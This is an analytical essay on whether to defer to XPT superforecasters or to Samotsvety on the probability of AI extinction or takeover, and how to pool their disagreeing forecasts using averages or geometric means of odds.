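# Choosing which skilled forecasters to defer to when they disagree about AI risk

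## The forecasting groups and what they estimated

Forecasts of AI risk are probabilities of events such as AI killing a large part of humanity, or taking power from it, by some date. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past frequency, and AI specialists disagree widely about it. Many people who want a number therefore use one from forecasters who have scored well on questions whose answers are now known.

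Forecasters with proven records also disagree about the risk from AI this century. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. (A superforecaster is someone whom the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, or its successor company has certified as highly accurate.) In September 2022 Samotsvety, a small team whose members had strong records on several forecasting platforms, published a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, takes over this century. A reader can side with either group, combine the two figures, or put track records aside and judge the arguments. Choosing sensibly depends on knowing who these forecasters are and exactly what they forecast.

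### How a forecaster earns a track record

On a forecasting platform, users give probabilities for questions that will have a definite answer, such as whether a certain head of government will leave office by the end of the year. Once the answer is known, the organisers score each forecast, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower scores are better.

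Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 70% to one that does not, and 20% to another that does not. The penalties are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the mistaken 70% forecast accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. The average penalty is 0.18, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time.

The score gives people a reason to state what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term reflects luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

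The Brier formula also barely penalizes forecasters for confusing very small probabilities. A forecaster who says 0.1% where the true chance is 1% gets an expected extra penalty of 0.009², or about 0.00008, which is too small to detect among the ordinary errors on a few hundred political questions. A good Brier score is therefore decent evidence that someone can tell 60% from 80%, but much weaker evidence that they can tell 1% from 0.1%, and part of the dispute about AI extinction is over probabilities in that lower range.

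### Who the forecasters are

The superforecasters came out of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited 3,365 volunteers. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the project ran for four years and gathered over a million forecasts on 500 questions. The researchers trained their volunteers to notice cognitive biases, put them in teams and combined their answers statistically. Some individuals beat the rest year after year, though the project had not set out to find them, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*.

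According to Bridget Williams's account of the XPT's results on biological risk, superforecasters could qualify for the tournament in two ways. Some had received the label in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, and the others had been top performers in later short-run tournaments that Good Judgment Inc. organised. In both cases the questions were mostly geopolitical or economic.

Samotsvety chose its members less formally. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it as a team on the forecasting platform INFER, then called Foretell, where they ranked near the top. They later invited people with very strong records and sensible written comments, mostly from Good Judgment Open and a few from INFER or Metaculus. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections. A few members are also superforecasters, so being a superforecaster does not by itself determine a person's estimate.

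Metaculus is a public platform that pools predictions from anyone who opens an account. It scores its users, but they don't need a good score for their forecasts to count. Lifland gave its AI estimates little weight for this reason, and because he thought the site rewarded quick forecasts on many questions.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described plans to team superforecasters with subject specialists on questions looking less than three years, about ten years, and thirty years or more ahead. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports 169 participants and 172 questions.

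FRI's publications differ on how the 169 participants divide. Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's figures must be right, because Hadshar's own results table lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI catastrophe. The main report's breakdown by field also totals 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI.

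Participants first forecast alone and wrote out their reasons. FRI then grouped them into teams, which discussed the questions and compiled the best arguments for low and high answers. Everyone could revise their forecasts until 31 October. FRI gave prizes for good rationales. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about 2100, so it rewarded the long-range forecasts by reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) had proposed that March. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the reward depended on that prediction.

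Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either side's views, although the organisers had hoped that discussion would bring them together. Attrition may have contributed, as about 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Readers raised these dropout rates in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

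Some participants also complained about quality in comments on Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. One wrote that FRI had apparently counted them as a superforecaster when they were not one, and another recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. These are anecdotes from anonymous commenters, and FRI's stated entry rule is stricter than these comments suggest. A few careless answers also usually have little effect on a median.

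### The estimates of 2022 and 2023

The XPT figures below are medians. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts on each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds (the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*)). For the conditional questions, both groups defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in nearly the same way, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would.

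| Forecasters | Date | Number | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 88 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 88 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | None | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | October 2022 | 29 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | None | 3% |
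| XPT AI experts | October 2022 | 30 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | None | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | Survey after the tournament | 78 | Human extinction by 2100 (by 2200) | AGI by 2070 | 1% (3%) |
| XPT AI experts | Survey after the tournament | 23 | Human extinction by 2100 (by 2200) | AGI by 2070 | 6% (7%) |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 11 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | No catastrophe before advanced AI exists | 25% (range 3–91.5%) |
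| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI, no end date | AGI by 2070 | 38% (range 4–98%) |
| Metaculus | 2023 | Open to all | AI failure cuts the population by over 10% by 2100 | None | 3.99% |
| Metaculus | 2023 | Open to all | AI failure cuts the population by over 95% by 2100 | None | 1.9% |

The Metaculus values are those Hadshar compared with the XPT results. In 2022, a reader of Samotsvety's forecast quoted 2 to 2.5% from the same series of Metaculus questions and asked how two sets of forecasters could differ by a factor of ten. The Metaculus estimates are higher than those of the XPT superforecasters and well below Samotsvety's.

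The superforecasters did not dismiss the risk of extinction, but they put the chance of it from all causes by 2100 at only 1%. AI was the largest single contributor they considered, at about five times their figure for nuclear war (0.074%). They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, at 4% against 2.13%.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Samotsvety's 25% is about 66 times the XPT's 0.38%, but this ratio overstates the disagreement because the two groups answered different questions. An AI system that seized power and left most people alive would count towards Samotsvety's estimate but not the XPT's, which covers only extinction. According to Hadshar's summary of their rationales, XPT teams arguing for low extinction numbers relied heavily on the difficulty of killing everyone. They argued that millions of people live in remote places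 and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Someone can accept that argument and still think a takeover likely.

The condition on Samotsvety's question matters much less. It excludes futures in which another disaster strikes before there are AI systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and have strategic awareness. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of any catastrophe this century at about 9%. Even if every such catastrophe came first and ruled out a later AI takeover, dropping the condition would lower Samotsvety's 25% only to about 23%.

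One commenter on a later FRI study, who considered AI takeover a serious danger, thought that only about a quarter of that danger would end in extinction or permanent collapse, because the economy would probably grow and whoever held power would keep some humans around. Purely as an illustration of how much the difference between takeover and extinction could matter, applying that fraction to Samotsvety's figure gives roughly 6%, which is still sixteen times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

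The conditional questions allow a better comparison because they take the arrival of AGI as given. Supposing AGI by 2070, Samotsvety gave 38% for an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters gave 1% for human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The events still differ, since an existential catastrophe also includes cases where people survive but humanity permanently loses its prospects. However, FRI's survey question named no cause of extinction, so the superforecasters' 1% strictly covers extinction from any cause, and their figure for AI alone could be lower. Wording alone could explain the gap only if fewer than one in twelve of the catastrophes Samotsvety had in mind would end in extinction by 2200.

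Samotsvety and the superforecasters seem to disagree more about what AGI would do than about when it will come. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Samotsvety gave 32% for AGI within twenty years and 73% by 2100, so its figure for 2070 must fall between those two, at about 2.5 to 5.6 times the superforecasters'. Samotsvety's estimate of the danger once AGI exists is 38 times the superforecasters' using the 2100 figure, and about 13 times using the 2200 figure. These comparisons are only a rough guide to the size of each disagreement, because medians from different questions do not multiply exactly.

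The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also put a single question to people on both sides. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a debate FRI held in April and May 2023 between eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI. Both sides estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. FRI chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and the concerned side consisted of experts rather than Samotsvety members, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far the forecasting groups as a whole disagree. But because both sides used the same definition, differing definitions cannot explain the whole dispute.

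### Disagreement inside each group

A group's headline figure doesn't show how much its members disagree. Samotsvety's eleven forecasters gave estimates from 3% to 91.5% on takeover. In odds, the highest is about 350 times the lowest, a larger ratio than the one between the two headline numbers being compared. The group's result also depends on which members are included. The estimate for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before they joined was 14%. Even a careful person's estimate can be unstable. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI most Samotsvety members had read, admitted that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were foremost in his mind.

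The superforecasters' spread is at least as striking. Their final median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but first-round answers ranged from zero to 21.9%. Averaged over 88 people, the highest answer alone would add about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, some 2,500 times the final median. FRI's choice of the median is reasonable for such lopsided data, but it means that "the superforecasters think 0.38%" describes the median forecaster rather than the whole group.

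That median also depends on which forecasters are included. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered the closing survey, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, two-fifths lower than when ten more people were included. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.088%. The top fifth of domain experts by the same measure, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all domain experts.

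Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when respondents answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An FRI employee, speaking personally, thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's two medians differed by a factor of about 750,000, so even a much weaker effect could matter.

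Disagreement remains wide in larger and more recent samples. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half the variation in expert forecasts about AI came from differences between experts and the rest from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

### What has changed since 2022

All of Samotsvety's figures, and the 0.38%, predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But FRI went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most of them kept their estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten.

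Superforecasters now appear to expect faster AI progress. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the panel's median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected it around 2047. The survey's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it sets a lower bar than full substitution for human labour. Even allowing for this, the difference from 13% by 2070 is large.

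The newest risk estimates come from the next LEAP survey, run in May and June 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100, at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The two figures can't be combined using the published weights for the scenarios, because those weights are predicted shares of votes, not probabilities that the scenarios come true. When FRI first asked about the scenarios, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid one fitted best. FRI reworded its report after criticism on this point, according to the discussion under its *Introducing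 LEAP* (2025).

Those medians are from experts. For superforecasters, FRI published a figure on a far smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median was 70%, compared with the experts' 62%, so superforecasters evidently do expect AI to do serious harm. Readers have to infer what they now think about extinction. A superforecaster who kept the 2022 view that AGI by 2070 would bring a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and adopted only the 2026 timeline, would still put the risk at about 1% or less, far below Samotsvety's range.

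## The case for siding with one group

Skill-based deference means adopting the probability given by whoever has the best track record instead of one's own. This is easy when only one group has a good record. On AI risk, a reader must first choose between two groups. The low-estimate group is the XPT superforecasters. The high-estimate group includes Samotsvety and other strong forecasters who put the probability of AI catastrophe at roughly 10% or more. Each group has defenders, whose reasons are mostly claims that evidence could support or undermine.

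### Reasons to trust the XPT superforecasters

After FRI summarised the tournament's AI results online, a reader asked how much weight Samotsvety's forecasts deserved, given how far they were from the superforecasters'. FRI's researchers gave three reasons to prefer the superforecasters: there were more of them, they had incentives, and those with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest probabilities. The researchers also gave two reasons to prefer Samotsvety, both marked as guesses: its forecasters had spent more time on the subject and had deeper technical expertise.

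The tournament had eight times as many forecasters as Samotsvety. If their errors were independent, averaging eight times as many forecasts would shrink the random error by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. Averaging would not remove errors that the members share, so a group's variety matters as well as its size. Six of Samotsvety's eleven forecasters had been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined the group. According to a comment on Hadshar's write-up, only 9% of the tournament's superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of its experts.

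Superforecasters also got their label from an outside body, which judged them on their scores and had no reason to care what they thought about AI, whereas Samotsvety chooses its own members. Someone who picks forecasters after hearing their views on AI can end up choosing them for those views rather than for their skill, and third-party certification guards against this.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considered whether this had biased the superforecasters' answers downwards and concluded that it probably had not. Most of FRI's prizes did not depend on predicting extinction, since it also rewarded rationales, reciprocal scores and correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a limited nuclear exchange. He also thought the probabilities were too low for anyone to bother adjusting them. Human survival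 to 2100 is only about 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' 0.38% as on the AI experts' 3%, so it would barely favour either estimate. This answers the charge of bias, but it also means that the incentives did little to reward accuracy on the extinction question itself. Samotsvety's members filled in a survey and published no reasons with their forecasts because they lacked the time.

The superforecasters had also heard four months of opposing arguments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, where most of the sceptics were superforecasters, neither side moved substantially towards the other, so the superforecasters' low estimates cannot be due only to unfamiliarity with the case for high risk. But Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament, recalled that discussion yielded little after the first couple of weeks. He said that many of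 his colleagues suspected AI progress was hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

Defenders of the superforecasters add that these forecasters were less committed to a view on AI beforehand. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than subject specialists. FRI's researchers later found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. This is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that people look for confirming evidence more freely when events won't soon embarrass them by proving them wrong. The suggestion also applies to sceptics, since the discussion changed their views just as little.

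Reciprocal scores support the same conclusion. In both groups, the best scorers gave lower estimates than their peers for AI catastrophe and extinction. For catastrophe, the top fifth of superforecasters estimated 1.82% and the top fifth of AI experts estimated 3%. FRI thinks these scores plausibly indicate accuracy about the distant future but says there is too little evidence to be sure.

The Brier score is much too coarse to show that superforecasters can tell 0.1% from 0.12%. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten therefore claims too much in discounting the concerned side's 20% because superforecasters are better calibrated and can make that distinction.

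### The argument from Tetlock's earlier results

Some readers thought the tournament settled the matter. TeddyW's forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* (2023) argued that Tetlock's previous research had shown that domain experts predict poorly and superforecasters do significantly better. It concluded that everyone should revise their views on AI risk, since the superforecasters had now put the risk of extinction far below the experts' figure.

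The first reply disputed that "the forecasters" think the risk is low. The commenter knew many excellent forecasters with much higher estimates and cited Samotsvety, whose record on relevant questions seemed excellent. Someone replied sarcastically that perhaps the commenter's sampling techniques were better than Tetlock's. This objection has some force, because people tend to know forecasters who share their interests. A third participant placed the median superforecaster at around the 99th percentile of forecasters but still expected Samotsvety's record to be better, especially on AI. They conceded that the tournament's superforecasters might have been better than the median.

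Other replies disputed what Tetlock had shown. The best-known study compared the Good Judgment Project with US intelligence analysts, but their forecasts were combined differently. The project used a purpose-built algorithm, while the analysts traded in a thin prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) summarises a review of this evidence by Arb Consulting, whose team included a Samotsvety member. Arb found that the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they also used a prediction market, and that the plain average of their forecasts did notably worse. Thirteen other studies in various fields were, taken together, inconclusive.

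TeddyW ranks superforecasters above AI specialists. Even if superforecasters did reliably beat experts, that would be no reason to prefer their 0.38% to Samotsvety's 25%, because Samotsvety is also a team of forecasters with good scores.

Participants in the thread also offered two explanations for the experts' higher numbers. The first was that people who work on AI safety owe their jobs and standing to the belief that the risk is high. Several participants rejected this because FRI had recruited AI experts rather than safety workers, and because AI developers have an equally strong motive to play the danger down. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. FRI's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, and a commenter suggested that the experts had stayed near that figure while the superforecasters felt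 free to depart from it. That would count in the superforecasters' favour. But a tournament participant whose own estimate was 22% suspected that the listed figures had kept estimates low, because forecasters treated the 10% from Toby Ord's book on existential risk as the alarmist position and did not want to exceed it. Nobody in either discussion had a test that could separate the two effects.

### Reasons to trust Samotsvety

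Samotsvety's defenders first point to its results against other forecasters. Samotsvety (2022) reports that the group won Foretell's first two seasons and built strong records elsewhere. According to Alexander, its relative Brier score, which compares a team with others answering the same questions, was about twice as good as the next-best team's. Superforecasters must meet a high standard, but Samotsvety recruited people near the top of several leaderboards.

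Alexander drew this conclusion himself in the same post at Astral Codex Ten, writing that if forecasting tournaments exist to show whom to trust, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'". He was discussing nuclear war just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Five Samotsvety members and three other forecasters had estimated a 24-in-a-million chance that someone in London would die in a nuclear explosion within the next month, and they did not recommend that people leave major cities. This suggests that the group is not generally alarmist, which makes its high estimate for AI more interesting. But a one-month question about a war is much closer to what forecasters practise on than a question about AI in 2100, and Alexander's remark does not show that their skill extends to such distant questions.

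The group's supporters also say it knows more about AI. Its members discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five had some AI expertise, though the one example Lifland gave was modest. He had researched the robustness of AI systems in his last year as an undergraduate, then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning. FRI's guess about technical depth is therefore reasonable, but the difference may be small.

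The members' reaction to the report is more persuasive. Lifland had expected them to be very sceptical, but almost all of them put the chance that power-seeking AI disempowers humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many said at least 10%. If people chosen for accuracy study an argument and come away worried, their worry is better evidence than that of people who joined a field because of that argument. The inference is weaker for the six members with a background in effective altruism, who may well have met the argument before.

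Finally, the defenders claim that Samotsvety's track record is closer to AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which ran Foretell, studies technology policy, whereas most superforecasters earned that title by forecasting geopolitics and economics. Hadshar concedes there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI.

Samotsvety received some support from a superforecaster who read its AI forecasts. This person agreed that superforecasters sometimes try less hard than they could because nobody rewards them for researching every question deeply. The reader placed individual superforecasters between Metaculus and an ideal group, and thought Samotsvety was close to the ideal, although it lacked the larger platforms' diversity and more sophisticated pooling methods.

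### Lifland's ranking of whom to defer to

Alongside Samotsvety's AI forecasts, Lifland published a ranking of the sources he would defer to on the risk of existential catastrophe from AI:

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time on forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her model of when transformative AI will arrive.
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts.
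3. A combined forecast from superforecasters.
4. Individual AI specialists who have great judgment but have not spent long on the question. He was least sure of this placing and thought they might belong as high as second.
5. Everything else, to which he gave little weight.

Lifland said he was biased, but was "pretty confident" from personal experience that Samotsvety's forecasters were better than superforecasters. Asked for evidence, he cited INFER, where no superforecaster had finished above him, Yagudin or Sempere, and two superforecaster predictions he had publicly doubted in advance. He agreed that a fair test would use questions chosen beforehand and said he would welcome a tournament between the groups. He put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 35%, higher than his group's estimate, and thought further reflection could move his number anywhere between 10% and 90%.

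A reader who followed his ranking and began with Carlsmith, one of his two examples of the best kind of source, would start well below 25%. Carlsmith originally put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. That date is thirty years earlier than Samotsvety's and the events differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Lifland put Metaculus in the bottom tier partly because he guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also publishes a version of its forecasts that gives better predictors more weight, but he found that it scored hardly any better than the ordinary version (0.438 against 0.426 on yes-or-no questions, where higher is better). This counts slightly against his position, which depends on selection for skill making a large difference. He could reply that reweighting a crowd selects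 for skill much less strongly than excluding all but its best members.

He was just as unimpressed by surveys of AI researchers, whose answers changed greatly with the wording of the question. He put the chance of roughly human-level AI by 2100 at 80%. He said that lowering his estimate to 70% would take a survey in which researchers gave about 25% with reasonably consistent answers, or about 10% if their answers were still inconsistent.

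### What counts as proof of skill

Both camps start from the rule that people should trust forecasters who have proved themselves, and that rule can draw one person toward both groups. Sixteen months after endorsing Samotsvety, Alexander found that none of his usual reasons for disagreeing with experts applied to the XPT, and he lowered his estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. His new estimate was still more than fifty times the superforecasters'.

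The camps disagree about what a forecaster must have proved. The superforecasters' defenders think an independently certified record across many subjects is enough, because it shows good judgment in general. Many people who work on AI hold the stricter view that the record must be in the field where one wants advice, since people who excel in one field often hold wild views in another. They would give little weight to a fine record on elections and wars. This stricter standard is hard for anyone to meet, because AI risk depends on technical progress, regulation and how quickly society adopts the technology, and nobody has a verified record on all three.

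It is not even obvious which field the question belongs to. A commenter on Hadshar's write-up argued that extinction by AI would require some kind of struggle between humanity and machines, so forecasting it is partly geopolitics, where superforecasters know more than software engineers do. Another replied that geopolitics offers familiar events and clear base rates (how often similar things have happened before), and AI offers neither. Both points seem right. Since the two groups disagree most about what happens once AGI exists, neither old elections nor recent AI results test the disputed judgment directly, and the choice between the groups rests on indirect evidence about four matters:

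- General skill. Samotsvety's members may be more accurate than typical superforecasters across ordinary questions, or may only have done well on a few platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, but that comparison leaves Samotsvety out.
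- Record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that tournament participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. Samotsvety needs to have done better for its claim to hold.
- Transfer to the long run. Both groups earned their reputations on questions that resolved fairly soon, and accuracy over months may or may not carry over to 2100.
- Study and selection. People who study AI risk for longer may give higher estimates because they have learned something, or because those who already found the subject alarming were the ones who chose to study it.

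## Combining the forecasts instead of choosing

A reader with no good reason to think one group better than the other can pool their forecasts, which means combining the probabilities into one by a rule, such as an average. In a hypothetical example, a low-estimate group gives an event a 1% chance and a high-estimate group gives it 25%. The gap resembles the real one, but here both groups define the event the same way.

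The simple average of the two forecasts is 13%. Under the Brier score, this pooled forecast gets a lower penalty, on average, than a group picked by coin toss, whether or not the event occurs. If it occurs, the two groups' penalties are 0.980 and 0.563, which average 0.771, while the pooled forecast's penalty is 0.757. If it doesn't occur, the groups' penalties average 0.031 and the pooled forecast's is 0.017. The same holds for any two forecasts that differ. One of the groups will beat the pooled forecast, so this argument applies only to readers who can't tell which group that will be.

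The other common rule is the geometric mean of odds, which Samotsvety used to combine its own members' forecasts. The odds here are 1 to 99 and 1 to 3. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 17.2, or a probability of about 5.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

Both rules allow unequal weights. In the first, the weights multiply the probabilities, and in the second they multiply the log-odds.

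| Weight on the 1% forecast against the 25% forecast | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 to 1 | 7% | 2.4% |
| Equal | 13% | 5.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 19% | 12% |
| 1 to 9 | 22.6% | 19% |

The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of group. Someone who trusts the high group three times as much as the low one but pools the odds arrives at 12%, close to the 13% they would get by trusting both equally and averaging the probabilities. A reader who favours the low group by three to one and averages the probabilities arrives at 7%, which is higher than the result for one who weights the groups equally and pools the odds.

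The average and the geometric mean of odds diverge further as the low forecast shrinks. In FRI's 2023 debate, the two sides' median forecasts for the same event were 0.12% and 20%. Their average is about 10% and their geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, a sixfold difference.

The difference between the two rules matters because most decisions about AI risk depend on probabilities much lower than 50%. A precaution worth taking only if the risk exceeds 10% would be justified at 13% but not at 5.5%. The difference would hardly matter if people only wanted to know whether a catastrophe was more likely than not. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, with equal weights, both rules give more than 50% exactly when the two forecasts add up to more than 100%.

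Readers must also choose whether to weight each group or each person equally. Weighting people equally would favour the XPT superforecasters over Samotsvety by 8 to 1, which in the example gives 3.7% when averaging the probabilities and 1.5% when combining the odds. But shared errors make the number of forecasters an unreliable basis for weighting, and whether past scores can supply better weights depends on how well they measure skill.

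### How partial confidence affects the average

Doubt about the low group changes the average by a much larger proportion than equal doubt about the high group. If a reader is 90% confident that the low group is the reliable one, the average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25% = 3.4%, more than three times the low group's own forecast. Nearly three-quarters of that 3.4% comes from the high group, which the reader distrusts. If the reader is instead 90% confident in the high group, the average is 22.6%, only about a tenth below that group's forecast.

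The reader would need to be about 96% confident in the low group to get down to 2%. The arguments for trusting the XPT superforecasters hardly justify that much confidence. So someone who only leans towards the superforecasters shouldn't simply adopt their number, at least if they combine forecasts this way.

The calculation assumes that if the low group is unreliable, the high group is right. A reader could think both might be unreliable. If the reader puts the remaining 10% of confidence on "neither" and falls back on a guess of 5% in that case, the result is 1.4%. The asymmetry remains, but its size depends on how seriously the reader takes the 25%.

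### What people say for each rule

The average is exactly right when one of two alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and each reading is equally likely, the overall probability is 55%.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* applies the same reasoning to experts. If one expert's probabilities are well calibrated and use all available information, the other experts' probabilities add nothing useful, and you have no idea which expert is the good one, you should average their probabilities. This advice suits a reader who thinks the dispute over AI is between two views of what advanced systems would do, one of which is roughly correct.

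The post's main objection to pooling odds is that the pooled probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes don't add up to the pooled probability that one of them happens. Suppose the low group's 1% consists of 0.1% for human extinction and 0.9% for a takeover that people survive, while the high group's 25% consists of 20% and 5%. Pooling the odds for each outcome separately gives 1.6% and 2.1%, a total of 3.7%, but pooling the odds for the combined event gives 5.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives 13% either way. Since forecasters of AI risk divide catastrophe in different ways, a reader who pools odds could get a different total just by using a more detailed questionnaire.

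Some commenters on the post replied that one can rescale the pooled probabilities whenever they must sum to 100%. The post's author answered that an event's probability would then depend on which other questions somebody happened to ask.

This consistency requires giving each person the same weight for every event. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out a theorem about rules for combining opinions on three or more possible outcomes. Weighted averages with these fixed weights are the only rules that preserve unanimous opinions and make the pooled probability of each event depend solely on the individual probabilities of that event. A reader who gives Samotsvety more weight on AI and the superforecasters more weight on nuclear war may end up with probabilities that don't add up.

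The argument for pooling odds is that the result is the same whether the reader pools before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both groups regard a new result as three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each group should triple its odds, so 1% becomes 2.9% and 25% becomes 50%. Pooling the odds gives 14.8% in either order. Averaging the probabilities gives 26.5% if the groups update first and 31% if the reader averages first. Dietrich and List think it is reasonable to require that the order not matter when everyone has the same information, partly because someone could otherwise manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose a fact.

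This objection applies to a reader who keeps the weights fixed, but not to one who treats them as probabilities and updates them too. If the reader averages because one group is probably right, the new result is also evidence about which group that is. The high group thought the result more likely, so its weight should rise, in this case from 50% to about 60%. With the new weights, the average is 31% in either order.

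*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result by O'Hagan and others that no rule can meet both requirements. It also reports other statisticians' response that a pooled probability is not any single person's belief and so need not behave like one. That response is reasonable for a committee's compromise, but less helpful to someone who intends to believe the pooled figure and act on it.

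*Support for geometric pooling* argues that pooling odds fits Bayesian updating better than averaging does, even when people share less of their information or start from different priors (the probabilities they held before considering particular evidence).

Pooling the odds also did slightly better on real forecasts. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, with recent forecasts counting for more, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116 and the average had 0.122. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, with exceptions. But the Metaculus comparison only included forecasts between 1% and 99%, so readers can't use it to decide how to treat a forecast of 0.1%.

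Supporters of pooling odds think the average throws away information in extreme forecasts. If the low group said 0.1% instead of 1%, the average would barely move, from 13% to 12.6%, while the geometric mean of odds would drop from 5.5% to 1.8%. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case where the outlier is right. Ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from the length of the sequence, and the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

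A third commenter built a simulation to show when extreme forecasts deserve more influence. Its experts all watched the same stream of information, but each stopped at a random time, and nobody knew who had stopped last. Forecasts tend to become more extreme as information comes in, so experts with extreme forecasts were usually better informed. Pooling the odds therefore did better than averaging.

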